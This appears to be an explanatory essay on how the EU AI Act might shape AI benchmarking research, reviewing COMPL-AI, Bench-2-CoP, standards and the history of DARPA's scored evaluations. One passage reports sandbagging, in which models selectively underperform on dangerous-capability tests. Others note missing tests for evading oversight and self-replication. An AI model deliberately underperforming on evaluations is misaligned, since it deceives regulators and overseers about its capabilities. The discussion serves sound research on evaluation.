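# Will the EU AI Act change what AI researchers measure? The evidence from earlier laws and government purchasing

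## How could a law change what AI researchers measure?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is a European Union regulation for companies and public bodies that develop, sell or use AI. The European Parliament voted for it in March 2024, and it entered into force that August. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. Many of its rules concern properties of AI systems. For example, software that sorts job applications must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and the people who use it must be able to interpret its output. Engineers have good tests for some of these properties, and poor tests or none for others.

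*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024), which presents a suite of tests based on the EU AI Act, predicted that the Act would greatly affect research into underexplored aspects of AI models and lead to better benchmarks for them. Its examples of areas with weak or missing tests included privacy, copyright and explainability, which is the extent to which a person can be told the reasons for a system's output.

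The EU AI Act puts duties on the firms and public bodies that supply or use AI, but it does not require academics to take up any topic. Whether it changes what researchers measure depends on what they already have reason to work on, and in machine learning, benchmarks strongly influence that.

### What a benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides the usual kind into four parts: a problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The problem is to identify the digit in each image.

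Suppose the evaluation portion held only five images, showing 3, 7, 7, 1 and 0, and a model answered 3, 7, 1, 1 and 0. It has made one mistake in five, so its error is 0.2 and its accuracy 80%. In general form the error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where *f* is the model, *D<sub>e</sub>* the evaluation set, *x<sub>i</sub>* an image and *y<sub>i</sub>* the correct digit. The function *ℓ* gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. On the real MNIST the best methods now reach about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in every 10,000 images, and researchers regard the problem as solved.

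A score such as 99.87% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, supports a claim about new images only under certain conditions. In the standard case, the model's builders have not trained it on the test images, those images are independent draws from the same source as the new ones, and there are enough of them that luck has little effect on the score. Even then, the claim covers only digits like those in MNIST. Anyone who concludes from the score that the model is good at reading handwriting has to add assumptions and defend them.

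The formula also needs a *y<sub>i</sub>*, a right answer for each item. A digit has one, but it is much less obvious what the right answer would be for "this system gave the applicant an adequate reason". Much of the difficulty with the properties in the Act comes from the fact that somebody has to settle this before anybody can compute a score.

### Why researchers work on what they can score

Most papers on new deep learning methods follow the same recipe, according to Trosten, a machine learning researcher at UiT in Norway. The researchers present a method, run it on a few well-known benchmarks and show that it beats its predecessors, which makes it worthy of publication. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the phrase "iron rule" for this habit.

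*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history that draws on interviews with researchers, officials and technology executives, gives the clearest account of how this affects the choice of topic. It found that a record score gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the main conferences. The safest career choice was then to take the current best method and improve it slightly. The paper gives the example of learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples. Early machine learning papers often included these curves, which gave credit to methods that learned from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced them, so researchers now get less credit for data efficiency, although it is no less useful than before.

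Koch and Peterson do not regard benchmarks as a mistake, because a shared score let researchers settle disputes that decades of argument had left open and helped the field absorb newcomers quickly. But they say it also led researchers to neglect whatever the score left out, including explainability.

Companies also select which benchmarks to highlight. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected every benchmark that 11 leading developers highlighted when they announced new models in 2025, and found 231 benchmarks across 139 releases. Of the 15 most popular, ten at least partly test mathematics and three more test coding. None of the 231 addresses bias, potential harms or safety. The study left out model cards, the technical documents where developers usually put their safety results, so it shows what companies advertise, not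 everything they test. The announcements still matter for research because they now largely define the state of the art that other people try to beat. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) of about 100 studies, points to money as one reason for this selection, since many benchmarks come from industry and centre on tasks with a high potential economic reward.

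A law could change what AI researchers measure by making a neglected property of AI systems worth money, or by helping to create a score for it where none exists.

### Which systems and models the Act covers

The Act's strictest rules for permitted uses apply to high-risk systems, which are defined by their purpose rather than how they work. They include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses credit, and safety components in infrastructure or in products such as surgical robots. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) lists the technical duties: risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers certify their own compliance for most of the uses that no earlier product law covered. Legislators have since postponed the high-risk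 duties.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers must write technical documentation that includes evaluation results, give information to the firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The most capable models can carry large-scale risk, which the Act calls systemic risk. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, attack them deliberately to find weaknesses (adversarial testing), report serious incidents, and protect the models against intruders.

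When a firm builds a CV sorter on top of a language model, the Act's rules for high-risk systems and its rules for general-purpose models both apply. The distinction still matters for measurement because some properties fall under only one set of rules. Guldimann and colleagues read the explainability provisions as applying to high-risk systems, the copyright duty as applying to general-purpose models, and privacy as concerning both, since the Act leaves existing data protection law in force. A delay or a weak test in one part of the law therefore need not affect the others.

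The Act explicitly mentions benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues point to the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, the criteria for deciding which models carry systemic risk, and the advisory bodies that should help develop new benchmarks. They list no similar provision for explainability or copyright.

### How a broad duty becomes technical

An engineer cannot test for an "appropriate" level of anything until someone specifies which quantity to measure, on what data, and what result is good enough. The Act leaves most of these choices to other documents.

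For high-risk systems, the main instrument is the harmonised standard, a European technical standard that standards organisations, led by CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. Under *Article 40* of the Act, once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, authorities presume that anyone who follows it complies with the duties it covers. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* describes the same arrangement. Following a standard is voluntary, but a firm that doesn't must show compliance another way, which few will want to do. If the standards organisations do not produce the standards, the Commission can write common specifications instead. In a 2026 text amending the Act, the Council of the EU acknowledged that the standards were late.

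A standard can contain a test that researchers could use as a benchmark, or it can describe how a company should organise its testing and keep records of it, which gives researchers very little to use. Who writes the standard also matters. Lewis and colleagues note that large multinational companies supply most members of standards committees, because smaller organisations and universities struggle to keep experts there for years, and they worry that the resulting standards will favour the firms the Act is supposed to regulate.

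For general-purpose models, the corresponding document is the Code of Practice, published in 2025, which is also voluntary. It sets out how providers can meet their duties, and those who sign can cite it as evidence of compliance. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the underlying rules. Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for these models.

### Four routes from a rule to a research agenda

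A law can influence researchers most directly through the firms it regulates. A company that could be fined for breaking the law will pay for products that help it comply, and researchers will build them. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) surveys tools that help a firm work out its position under the Act, and mentions other products, including documentation templates and machine-readable compliance cards. But a firm needs only what will satisfy the authority. Guldimann and colleagues found that most of the free tools available in 2024 were simple questionnaires for finding out a system's risk category. If a questionnaire is enough, researchers can meet the demand from firms without learning to measure anything.

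Public bodies can also fund measurement research themselves, even on properties with no commercial value, though the funding can stop at the next budget. From the late 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, tied grants to benchmark scores. On a smaller scale, Eriksson and colleagues, who are European Commission researchers, wrote their review as the first step in a project to develop a framework for trustworthy benchmarks.

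An official test could also change what researchers measure, because it would give rivals a common target. A laboratory with no interest in European law may still want to beat a competitor on a test that everyone recognises, and a doctoral student can build a thesis on the attempt. This fits the field's habits better than anything else a legislator could do, but it requires a test to exist, and it has side effects. Eriksson and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They describe a check of the language model GPT-4 on programming problems from the website Codeforces. The model regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted later, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Legal consequences would also give developers a reason to want low scores. A high capability score can help to place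 a model in the systemic-risk class, which carries extra duties, so a developer could gain from a model that performs below its ability on the test. Researchers call this sandbagging, and they have shown that models can do it selectively on tests of dangerous capabilities.

Finally, a law gives researchers a reason to cite for doing their work. Every paper has to say why its subject matters, and "the law now requires it" is a good answer for both reviewers and funders. Guldimann and colleagues called for more work on explaining language models "given the newly emerged regulatory demand". *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) includes a table that matches the parts of its method to articles of the Act and to the Code of Practice. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the Act may bring a "regulatory turn" in research on AI ethics, because it gives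 people a concrete motive to invest in open questions and agree on answers. But adding a citation takes only one sentence, and the researcher may have wanted to do the work anyway. Of the four routes, this one is the most visible in the literature, but these citations are the weakest evidence that a law changed what researchers measure.

### Attention, measurement and practice

"A large effect on research" could mean that a rule leads to more research on a property (*attention*), an accepted test for it (*measurement*), or systems that do better on it (*practice*).

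A law can prompt a lot of research on a topic without producing an accepted measurement or changing practice. In an invented example, a country requires translation software in hospitals to be "suitably cautious". Within three years, the number of papers on cautious translation rises from 20 a year to 400, and most of them mention the law in the first paragraph. One group counts how often a system declines to translate an unclear sentence, another asks nurses to rate the output, and a third compares the system's stated confidence with its actual mistakes. The three methods rank the same products in three different orders, and no standards body picks one. Each supplier chooses the method that makes its product look best and adds a page on caution to the manual. The inspectors accept the page because they have no standard to check it against, and patients get the same translations as before.

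Suppliers may ignore an accepted test because nobody enforces a minimum score. Practice can also change with hardly any research, if suppliers withdraw the feature that the law makes risky.

The forecast by Guldimann and colleagues about research and benchmarks concerns attention and measurement. They separately predicted a change in practice, with developers adjusting their models to do better on properties the Act covers. Evidence of a change in attention, measurement or practice is not evidence of a change in the other two, and a count of papers measures only attention.

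### How to tell whether the rule was the cause

Research on a topic can grow after a law passes for reasons unrelated to the law. Three checks help show whether the law caused the growth, though none is conclusive.

One way to test whether a law changed what researchers measure is to check whether the work began before the rule. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey of AI safety benchmarks by Röttger and colleagues, who found that roughly 46% of those they identified dated from 2023. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, so the final text cannot have caused that surge. But the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, and researchers could have started work in anticipation. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would also explain a burst of safety testing in 2023, even without the Act. For each piece of evidence, one has to decide whether the relevant date is when the law was proposed, when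 it was adopted, or when the duty applies.

Another check is whether research on a regulated topic grew faster than research on comparable topics. If papers on privacy double while papers on AI in general also double, there is no extra growth to attribute to the law. Some topics grow very fast without any legal duty. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' data appeared in 2025, and commercial interest in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, is enough to explain this. A good comparison topic resembles the regulated one in everything except the regulation, but such topics are hard to find because the Act covers so many properties that it affects most of AI evaluation.

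The remaining check is whether the work measures what the rule requires. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) presents a benchmark that clearly exists because of the Act. It uses 110 open-ended questions about the regulation to compare eight AI assistants on correctness, quality of references, conciseness, tone and speed. This tests how well an assistant knows the law, and an assistant could answer every question correctly without being robust or explainable. A count of "benchmarks that concern the AI Act" would still include this benchmark.

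Most mismatches are harder to see than this one. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image classifier that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy but had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains from the training data, performance fell by over 20%. A test of explainability could similarly reward convincing explanations, whether or not they describe how the system reached its answer.

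## Which properties named in the Act could benchmarks not measure?

Guldimann and colleagues published COMPL-AI in October 2024 and described it as the first attempt to turn the whole Act into tests for large language models. The models they tested are long out of date, so the scores are now less useful than the gaps in the suite, which show what researchers could not measure when the law was new.

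Three of the paper's 12 authors, including a lead author, worked at LatticeFlow AI, a Swiss company that assesses AI systems for businesses. The others came from ETH Zurich and INSAIT, an institute at Sofia University. LatticeFlow AI (2024) announced the suite as the first compliance-centred evaluation of public generative models. A year later the company launched a commercial assessment platform, and TechIntelPro's *LatticeFlow AI Launches AI GO! for Evidence-Based Governance* (2025) mentions the company's part in COMPL-AI among the product's credentials. LatticeFlow stands to gain if the Act makes firms pay for tests, which is a reason for caution about the paper's forecast. It is less reason to doubt the paper's findings about missing and failed tests, since a company that sells tests would prefer to have good ones. The suite has no official standing, although European Commission spokesperson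 Thomas Regnier welcomed it, according to Tech Monitor's *LatticeFlow AI introduces EU compliance evaluation framework for generative AI*.

### From six principles to a score

Guldimann and colleagues started from six of the non-binding principles for trustworthy AI in Recital 27 of the Act's preamble. For each principle, they gathered the relevant articles and rewrote the legal obligations in them as technical requirements, using terms for properties that researchers already study. Then they looked for published benchmarks that fit these requirements.

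For example, the team turned the Act's "appropriate level" of robustness into a requirement called "robustness and predictability" and chose five tests for it. One takes 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and changes the wording in ten ways, such as adding typing errors or swapping in synonyms. The score is the model's accuracy on the altered questions divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. A model that gets 80% of the originals and 76% of the altered questions right scores 0.95. The Act doesn't specify whether 0.95 is appropriate, and the team set no pass mark.

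The same procedure produced 18 requirements, and the team found benchmarks for 12 of them. Three of the other six concern documents, such as a general description of the model. For environmental impact, the team used a form on which the developer enters the hardware and time used in training. The team had neither a test nor a form for the last two, explainability and corrigibility.

The team tested 12 models without the software and people that surround a model in use. All but three (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus) had freely downloadable weights. Each test gave a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The team averaged the test scores for each requirement, then the requirement scores for each principle, and then the principle scores to get an overall score.

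| Principle | Requirement with a benchmark | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None, because it concerns whole systems | – |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness and predictability | 0.53–0.90 |
| | Resilience to cyberattack | 0.27–0.80 |
| Privacy and data governance | Suitability of training data | Not run |
| | No copyright infringement | 0.98–1.00 |
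| | User privacy | 1.00 for all |
| Transparency | Capabilities and limitations | 0.48–0.91 |
| | Interpretability | 0.61–0.98 |
| | Disclosure that the user is talking to an AI | 0.36–1.00 |
| | Traceability of generated text | 0.00 for all |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias | 0.65–0.86 |
| | Absence of discrimination | 0.37–0.63 |
| Social and environmental well-being | Harmful content and toxicity | 0.96–0.99 |

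Only seven of the 12 requirements usefully distinguish between the models. The other five fail to do so for different reasons, and what a law could do about each failure depends on the reason.

### Missing tests, and tests that no model could fail

High scores on toxicity may reflect real success, which Guldimann and colleagues credit to the training that teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests. The models scored zero on traceability because none came with a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a detector recognise generated text. The suite had a workable test for watermarks. It counts how much of a model's text the detector catches, before and after paraphrasing, and gives zero if the detector wrongly flags more than 1% of human writing. Developers of the closed models had not released a watermark, and current methods do not suit models that anyone can download.

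The team could not test any developer's training data because they had no access to it. Their test looks for toxic sentences and for hostile language around words such as "female" or "Jewish". They did run it on 2,000 samples from the Pile, a public collection of training text, so the method was usable.

The suite tests user privacy by having the model complete a sentence that begins "The email address of", followed by a person's name from the Pile, and comparing the answer with the real address. All 12 models scored 1.00. They may have memorised no personal data, or the test may have used the wrong people and the wrong method, and the score does not show which. Because the team did not know what data most of the models were trained on, they judged the test largely ineffective.

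The copyright test has the same weakness. It gives the model the beginnings of 1,000 passages from copyrighted books and lets it continue. If the continuation overlaps heavily with the original, or differs from it by fewer than five single-character edits, the suite counts the passage as memorised. The score doesn't cover material outside this sample, and memorisation is notoriously difficult to quantify. The test also doesn't measure whether a developer has met the Act's duty to have a copyright policy, which must respect owners who have reserved their rights. A developer could ignore every such reservation and still score 1.00 if the model didn't reproduce these books.

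Developers could already measure privacy and copyright better, because they know what is in their training data and the suite accepts any list of personal details or any set of texts. Requiring them to run such tests on their own data, or to open the data to others, might therefore improve measurement more than new research would.

Disclosure would not help with explainability. The Act asks providers of high-risk systems to describe, "where applicable", how a system can help explain its output. Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate tools for explaining what a language model writes, and no rigorous way to measure how well an explanation works.

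Corrigibility had no agreed technical definition either. The team took the term from Article 7, which sets out how the Commission may add uses of AI to the high-risk list. One factor is whether people can easily correct or reverse an outcome. That depends mostly on things outside the model. An employer, for example, can reopen a rejected application if it has kept the file, whichever model did the sorting. Article 7 only makes irreversible outcomes a reason for stricter classification. It does not oblige any provider to build a corrigible system, so the legal pressure to invent a test is weaker than for explainability.

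### Calibration in place of interpretability

The team knew of no method that could interpret a large language model's output at a realistic scale, so they measured calibration instead. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and then compares, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct answers:

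$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the total number of answers, *M* is the number of bins and |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of answers in bin *m*. Within that bin, acc(*B<sub>m</sub>*) is the share of answers that are correct and conf(*B<sub>m</sub>*) is the average confidence.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. On five of them it is 90% confident and gets three right. On the other five it is 60% confident and also gets three right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 in the first group and zero in the second, so the calibration error is 5/10 × 0.3 + 5/10 × 0 = 0.15. Subtracting the error from one, so that higher scores are better, gives 0.85. Llama 2-70B scored 0.86 for interpretability in COMPL-AI.

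The suite measured calibration with two tests. In the first, the model answered trivia questions and then judged, in a second prompt, whether each answer was correct. In the second, the model picked the film that a row of emoji represented, and the suite used the probabilities the model assigned to the titles as its confidence. GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.0 and 0.954 on the two tests, and Qwen1.5-72B scored 0.786 and 0.428.

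Calibration helps people decide how far to trust an answer. Guldimann and colleagues list GPT-4 Turbo at 0.98 for "interpretability" in their results, but they acknowledge that calibration leaves out other aspects of interpretability, and it may leave out most of what the Act asks for. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer, and is right 60% of the time, has a calibration error of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Calibration also wouldn't tell a recruiter why the software ranked a candidate last.

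### How averaging hid the gaps

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, based on the five principles that had benchmarks:

$$\frac{0.83 + 1.00 + 0.71 + 0.68 + 0.98}{5} = \frac{4.20}{5} = 0.84$$

The 1.00 is for privacy and data governance, which combines the privacy and copyright tests. Without it, the average is 3.20 / 4 = 0.80. Removing it also lowers Mistral-7B, one of the two lowest-scoring models, from 0.72 to 0.66. An uninformative test with a near-perfect result raised all the scores, the weak ones most, and so made the models look more alike.

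Oddly, equal weighting also made toxicity count twice as much as robustness. Toxicity was the only requirement with a benchmark under its principle, so it made up a fifth of the overall score, while robustness shared its fifth with resilience to cyberattack. The privacy and toxicity principles together contributed 0.40 of Llama 2-7B's overall score of 0.72.

The suite also left missing results out of its averages. Claude 3 Opus's robustness score of 0.81 is based on two of the five tests, because the team could not run the others. The suite had no tests for explainability and corrigibility and excluded both from the overall score, so readers cannot tell from an overall score of 0.84 that two properties were untested.

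### What the forecast commits its authors to

The last of the paper's four takeaways is the forecast that the Act "will have a large impact on researching underexplored aspects of AI models". It gives no date, no measure of "large", and no estimate of how much of this research would have happened anyway.

The forecast covers two different groups of properties. Researchers do not yet agree on what to measure for explainability and corrigibility, and would have to settle that first. Tests existed for privacy, copyright and interpretability, but they were inconclusive, covered only part of the property, or were too remote from real use. For privacy, a test that some current models fail, for reasons that matter outside the test, could be enough to count as success.

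Guldimann and colleagues seem to assume that a legal demand without a matching tool will attract researchers to the problem. They also call for clear technical standards and expect these to shape model development, so their forecast partly depends on what the standards contain. But a legal demand can also lead to paperwork instead, such as COMPL-AI's own form for environmental impact.

### What do the popular benchmarks cover?

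Whereas COMPL-AI started from the law and looked for benchmarks, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) started from the benchmarks that developers already report and assessed how well they match the Code of Practice. It used the Code's list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities that matter for systemic risk. Capabilities are things a model can do, such as finding weaknesses in software, and propensities are things it tends to do, such as inventing facts. The list does not include explainability, privacy or copyright, so the study examines a different set of gaps from COMPL-AI's.

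The team read the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They chose five of these: MMLU, BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common falsehoods), CommonsenseQA and Big Bench Hard (varied tasks that models find difficult). They then added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. The six contain 194,955 questions, 59% of them from MMLU.

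There were too many questions to label by hand, so experts labelled a sample of 597, and the team tried three language models on the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts most closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The team then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the whole collection.

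The team reports that the benchmarks devoted an average of 61.6% of their relevant questions to hallucination, the invention of facts, and 31.2% to unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, carry out AI research on its own, or collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. There were 31 questions on offensive hacking and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

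The percentages are unweighted averages over the six benchmarks, so TruthfulQA's 790 questions count as much as MMLU's 115,700. If one pools the questions instead, about 54% have the hallucination label. A question can have several labels, so the category percentages add up to about 136%. The published counts reproduce the 61.6% only when one divides by all the questions in each benchmark, not just the relevant ones.

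That label overstates what the questions measure. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues concede that this treats not knowing an answer as if it were making one up. In Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, the same number as for hallucination, and 1,855 as tests of unreliability. The team concludes that harmful use is a high priority in this benchmark. It seems more likely that Gemini attached the same set of labels to one question after another. The experts had checked only 30 questions from this benchmark.

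The study's broader claims rely on these labels. The Code doesn't connect the list to its four main systemic risks, so the team devised its own mapping. It counted hallucination, bias and the handling of several media as parts of harmful manipulation, added up the labels, and arrived at 88.2% coverage. Much of that coverage therefore consists of ordinary exam questions, which provide very little evidence about whether a model could manipulate a population.

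The zeros are more believable, but they follow largely from the choice of benchmarks. All six are sets of questions with fixed answers, and nobody would expect such a test to show whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The team excluded coding and mathematics tests because it judged that they had little to do with safety. Its own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but the six include none of these, which may help explain why only 17 questions concerned weapons of mass destruction. The check against the experts doesn't help much with rare topics, because at a rate of 17 in 194,955, a sample of 597 would probably contain no such question.

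Prandi and colleagues defend the selection by saying they wanted to examine the evidence developers offer publicly. They know that companies also commission confidential tests from groups such as METR and Apollo. Given that aim, their main result stands: the general benchmarks in developers' public reports offer almost no evidence about loss of control. Suitable tests may still have existed in 2025.

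The study appeared in August 2025, a month after the final text of the Code, so its list could have come from a draft. That would make little difference, because exam questions do not test self-replication, however the Code words it. The study's four systemic risks are also those in the final Code, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes it, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) confirms that the Code covers adaptive learning and collusion between AI systems.

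### What later work has filled in

The gap in systemic risk has narrowed most. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks, including loss of control, and ran them on 18 models. They cite *Bench-2-CoP* and the gaps it found as the closest earlier work. Because models may have seen the public items in training, the team scores the models only on reworded versions and on longer scenarios that place the same request in a realistic job, with invented documents and instructions.

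They report both an average score and a worst-case score, which counts only the lowest score for each item. Claude Sonnet 5 drops from an average of 87.9 out of 100 to a worst case of 73.1, and Llama 3.1 8B drops from 72.4 to 35.8. Some of that drop is automatic, because the lowest of several varying scores is always below their average. A human checker also found that only 83% of the sampled rewritten versions still tested the original harm, and only 67% of those on manipulation did.

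The index mainly measures how models behave when someone asks for something harmful or puts them under pressure. For capability, it uses a general intelligence score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It therefore does not directly measure whether a model can evade oversight or replicate itself, which is the gap Prandi and colleagues found. The evidence on loss of control is also thin in places, because the comparison of automated grading with human judgement used only five responses in that category. Emmerson and colleagues say the index is not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance.

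There has been much less progress on the properties that COMPL-AI singled out. ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI have rebuilt the suite on software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and scores from the old and new versions are not comparable. By March 2026 the list of tests in the project's online code repository, *COMPL-AI*, had grown to 27. Nine measured general capabilities, up from five in the original. Interpretability still had only the same two calibration tests, and there was no test of explainability or corrigibility. The old privacy and copyright tests had been removed without replacement. Overall, the suite had fewer tests for the properties in the forecast than when the forecast was made. The makers describe the update as unfinished and plan to cover the Code's chapter on safety and security, so they may yet add tests for other properties too.

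Others have tried to make the Act's duties checkable by choosing thresholds where the Act gives none. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) breaks the technical duties for high-risk systems into 43 criteria that a computer can check, and states every threshold. On the two systems examined, this method reproduced the findings of a manual expert audit with about a quarter of the labour. The paper nonetheless concludes that existing tools cannot verify these duties for generative systems. The failures it reports also depend on one reading of the law, and official standards might differ from that reading.

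*VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that BNP Paribas uses to review language models before deployment. The dashboard keeps COMPL-AI's 18 requirements and can score the same 12 that COMPL-AI could. It also measures the electricity that each test run consumes, for example 0.0169 kilowatt-hours for Llama 3.1 8B, but the Act's documentation duty also covers the electricity used in training, which the bank cannot observe. Named human reviewers score explainability and corrigibility using a guide because, two years after COMPL-AI, the two properties still have "no agreed technical definition".

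The dashboard's privacy test scans 230 invented banking documents for planted personal details without querying the model, so the four models in the published trial all scored 0.728. They also all scored 1.000 on robustness, because the bank's setup could run only a simplified check. The two results make up 40% of the weight in the dashboard's headline figure, the Trust Factor. Llama 3.1 8B's Trust Factor was 66.4 out of 100, and 34.6 of those points came from these two results, which were the same for every model in the trial. Quériaux and colleagues disclose this, and the dashboard marks the robustness result as a substitute.

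## What happened when governments funded, bought or tested technology by measured results?

Guldimann and colleagues expected that a legal demand would draw researchers towards properties that nobody could yet measure well. US government agencies have made similar demands since the 1980s, so we can now see the results. DARPA judged the speech and language research it funded by test scores, the Defense Department published security criteria for the computers it bought, and Congress ordered tests of biometric technology after the attacks of September 2001. An agency that funds research or buys the product usually has more power over engineers than a regulator does, so the EU AI Act may well have a weaker effect than these programmes had.

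### Benchmarks for buying computers

Computer buyers used benchmarks before machine learning researchers did. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) explains that buyers would run the same program on several machines to find the best purchase. In 1962 the Auerbach Corporation developed its Standard EDP Reports, which compared machines on typical tasks so that buyers didn't have to weigh up every feature separately. By 1976 the US government was choosing computer systems with the help of standard libraries of mock programs for jobs such as file management and word processing.

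Public buyers had a particular reason to standardise their tests. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) notes that a public body has to compare vendors fairly and thoroughly, while a private company may prefer a cheaper, less rigorous test.

### Why DARPA began to pay for scores

AI research had no such discipline. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work DARPA supported, gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Researchers made and broke many promises of this kind. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Labs, wrote of speech recognition, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." From 1975 to 1986 the US government funded no research on speech recognition or machine translation.

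Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted the funding by making evaluation a condition of it. Church and Hestness believe that no other kind of programme could have won money in America at the time (*A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, 2019). A talk at the 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science described the method as an attempt to guard against fraud, and said it turned out to have much wider benefits.

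This way of organising research is called the common task framework. Raji and colleagues list its three elements: a public set of training data with the right answers, a group of competitors who try to build a system that predicts those answers, and a referee who scores the systems on data the competitors have not seen. The referee for DARPA's programmes was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement agency with no stake in any of the methods. *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Linguistic Data Consortium, 2018), the slides of a talk by Mark Liberman, adds that competitors had to reveal their methods to the sponsor and to each other when they received their results. A winning team therefore could not keep its technique secret and still receive the next grant.

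Speech recognition suited this arrangement because a person can write down what a speaker said. The usual score is the word error rate:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

*S* is the number of words the system replaced with a wrong one, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it inserted, and *N* the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose someone says "show me flights to Boston on Monday" and the system writes "show me flight to Austin Monday". It has replaced two of the seven words and dropped one, so its error rate is 3/7, or about 43%. Systems that work in completely different ways can be compared by this rate, and a programme manager with no knowledge of phonetics can see whether it falls from one year to the next.

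DARPA's speech programme produced TIMIT, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes as an influential early benchmark. Similar contests followed in other areas, including the Text REtrieval Conferences (TREC), which later added a track for legal searches.

### What the scores did to language research

DARPA tested its grant holders about twice a year, and some of them resented it at first. Then they began running the tests themselves, eventually every hour. A researcher could make a small change, keep it if the error rate fell, and try another. Some groups without DARPA funding joined too, which suggests that the shared data and the comparison with rivals attracted people even without the money.

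Publishing changed just as much. Church and Hestness say that few language papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but nearly all did a decade later.

The scores also affected which methods survived. Much early language software relied on rules written by experts, and its makers could defend it as a good account of grammar, but word error rate counts only transcription mistakes. Statistical systems learned from the shared data and could improve with more of it, even if no one could explain the results. Freiesleben and Zezulka credit DARPA's authority and resources with making the framework a norm and helping to move AI from symbolic methods, such as hand-written rules, to machine learning.

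Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 language researchers about how their field had changed. Senior interviewees remembered "patient money" from DARPA, which required neither deliverables nor a statement of work. Researchers showed small demonstrations to colleagues they knew personally, and a project counted as a success if it did something no machine had done before. One interviewee said that after Anthony Tether became DARPA's director in 2001, the agency wanted to see the metrics every year. Some interviewees regretted that funders were no longer willing to take risks and would not support ideas that scored badly at first. Their main example was neural networks, which were out of favour until about 2011.

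Others disagreed sharply, saying that benchmarks brought people together and helped the field abandon elegant techniques that worked poorly. Neural networks fit both accounts. Tests of this kind seem to have held them back at first, but they later became dominant largely by winning benchmarks. According to Eriksson and colleagues, Koch and Peterson argue that this success then pushed out other approaches, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, after about 2014.

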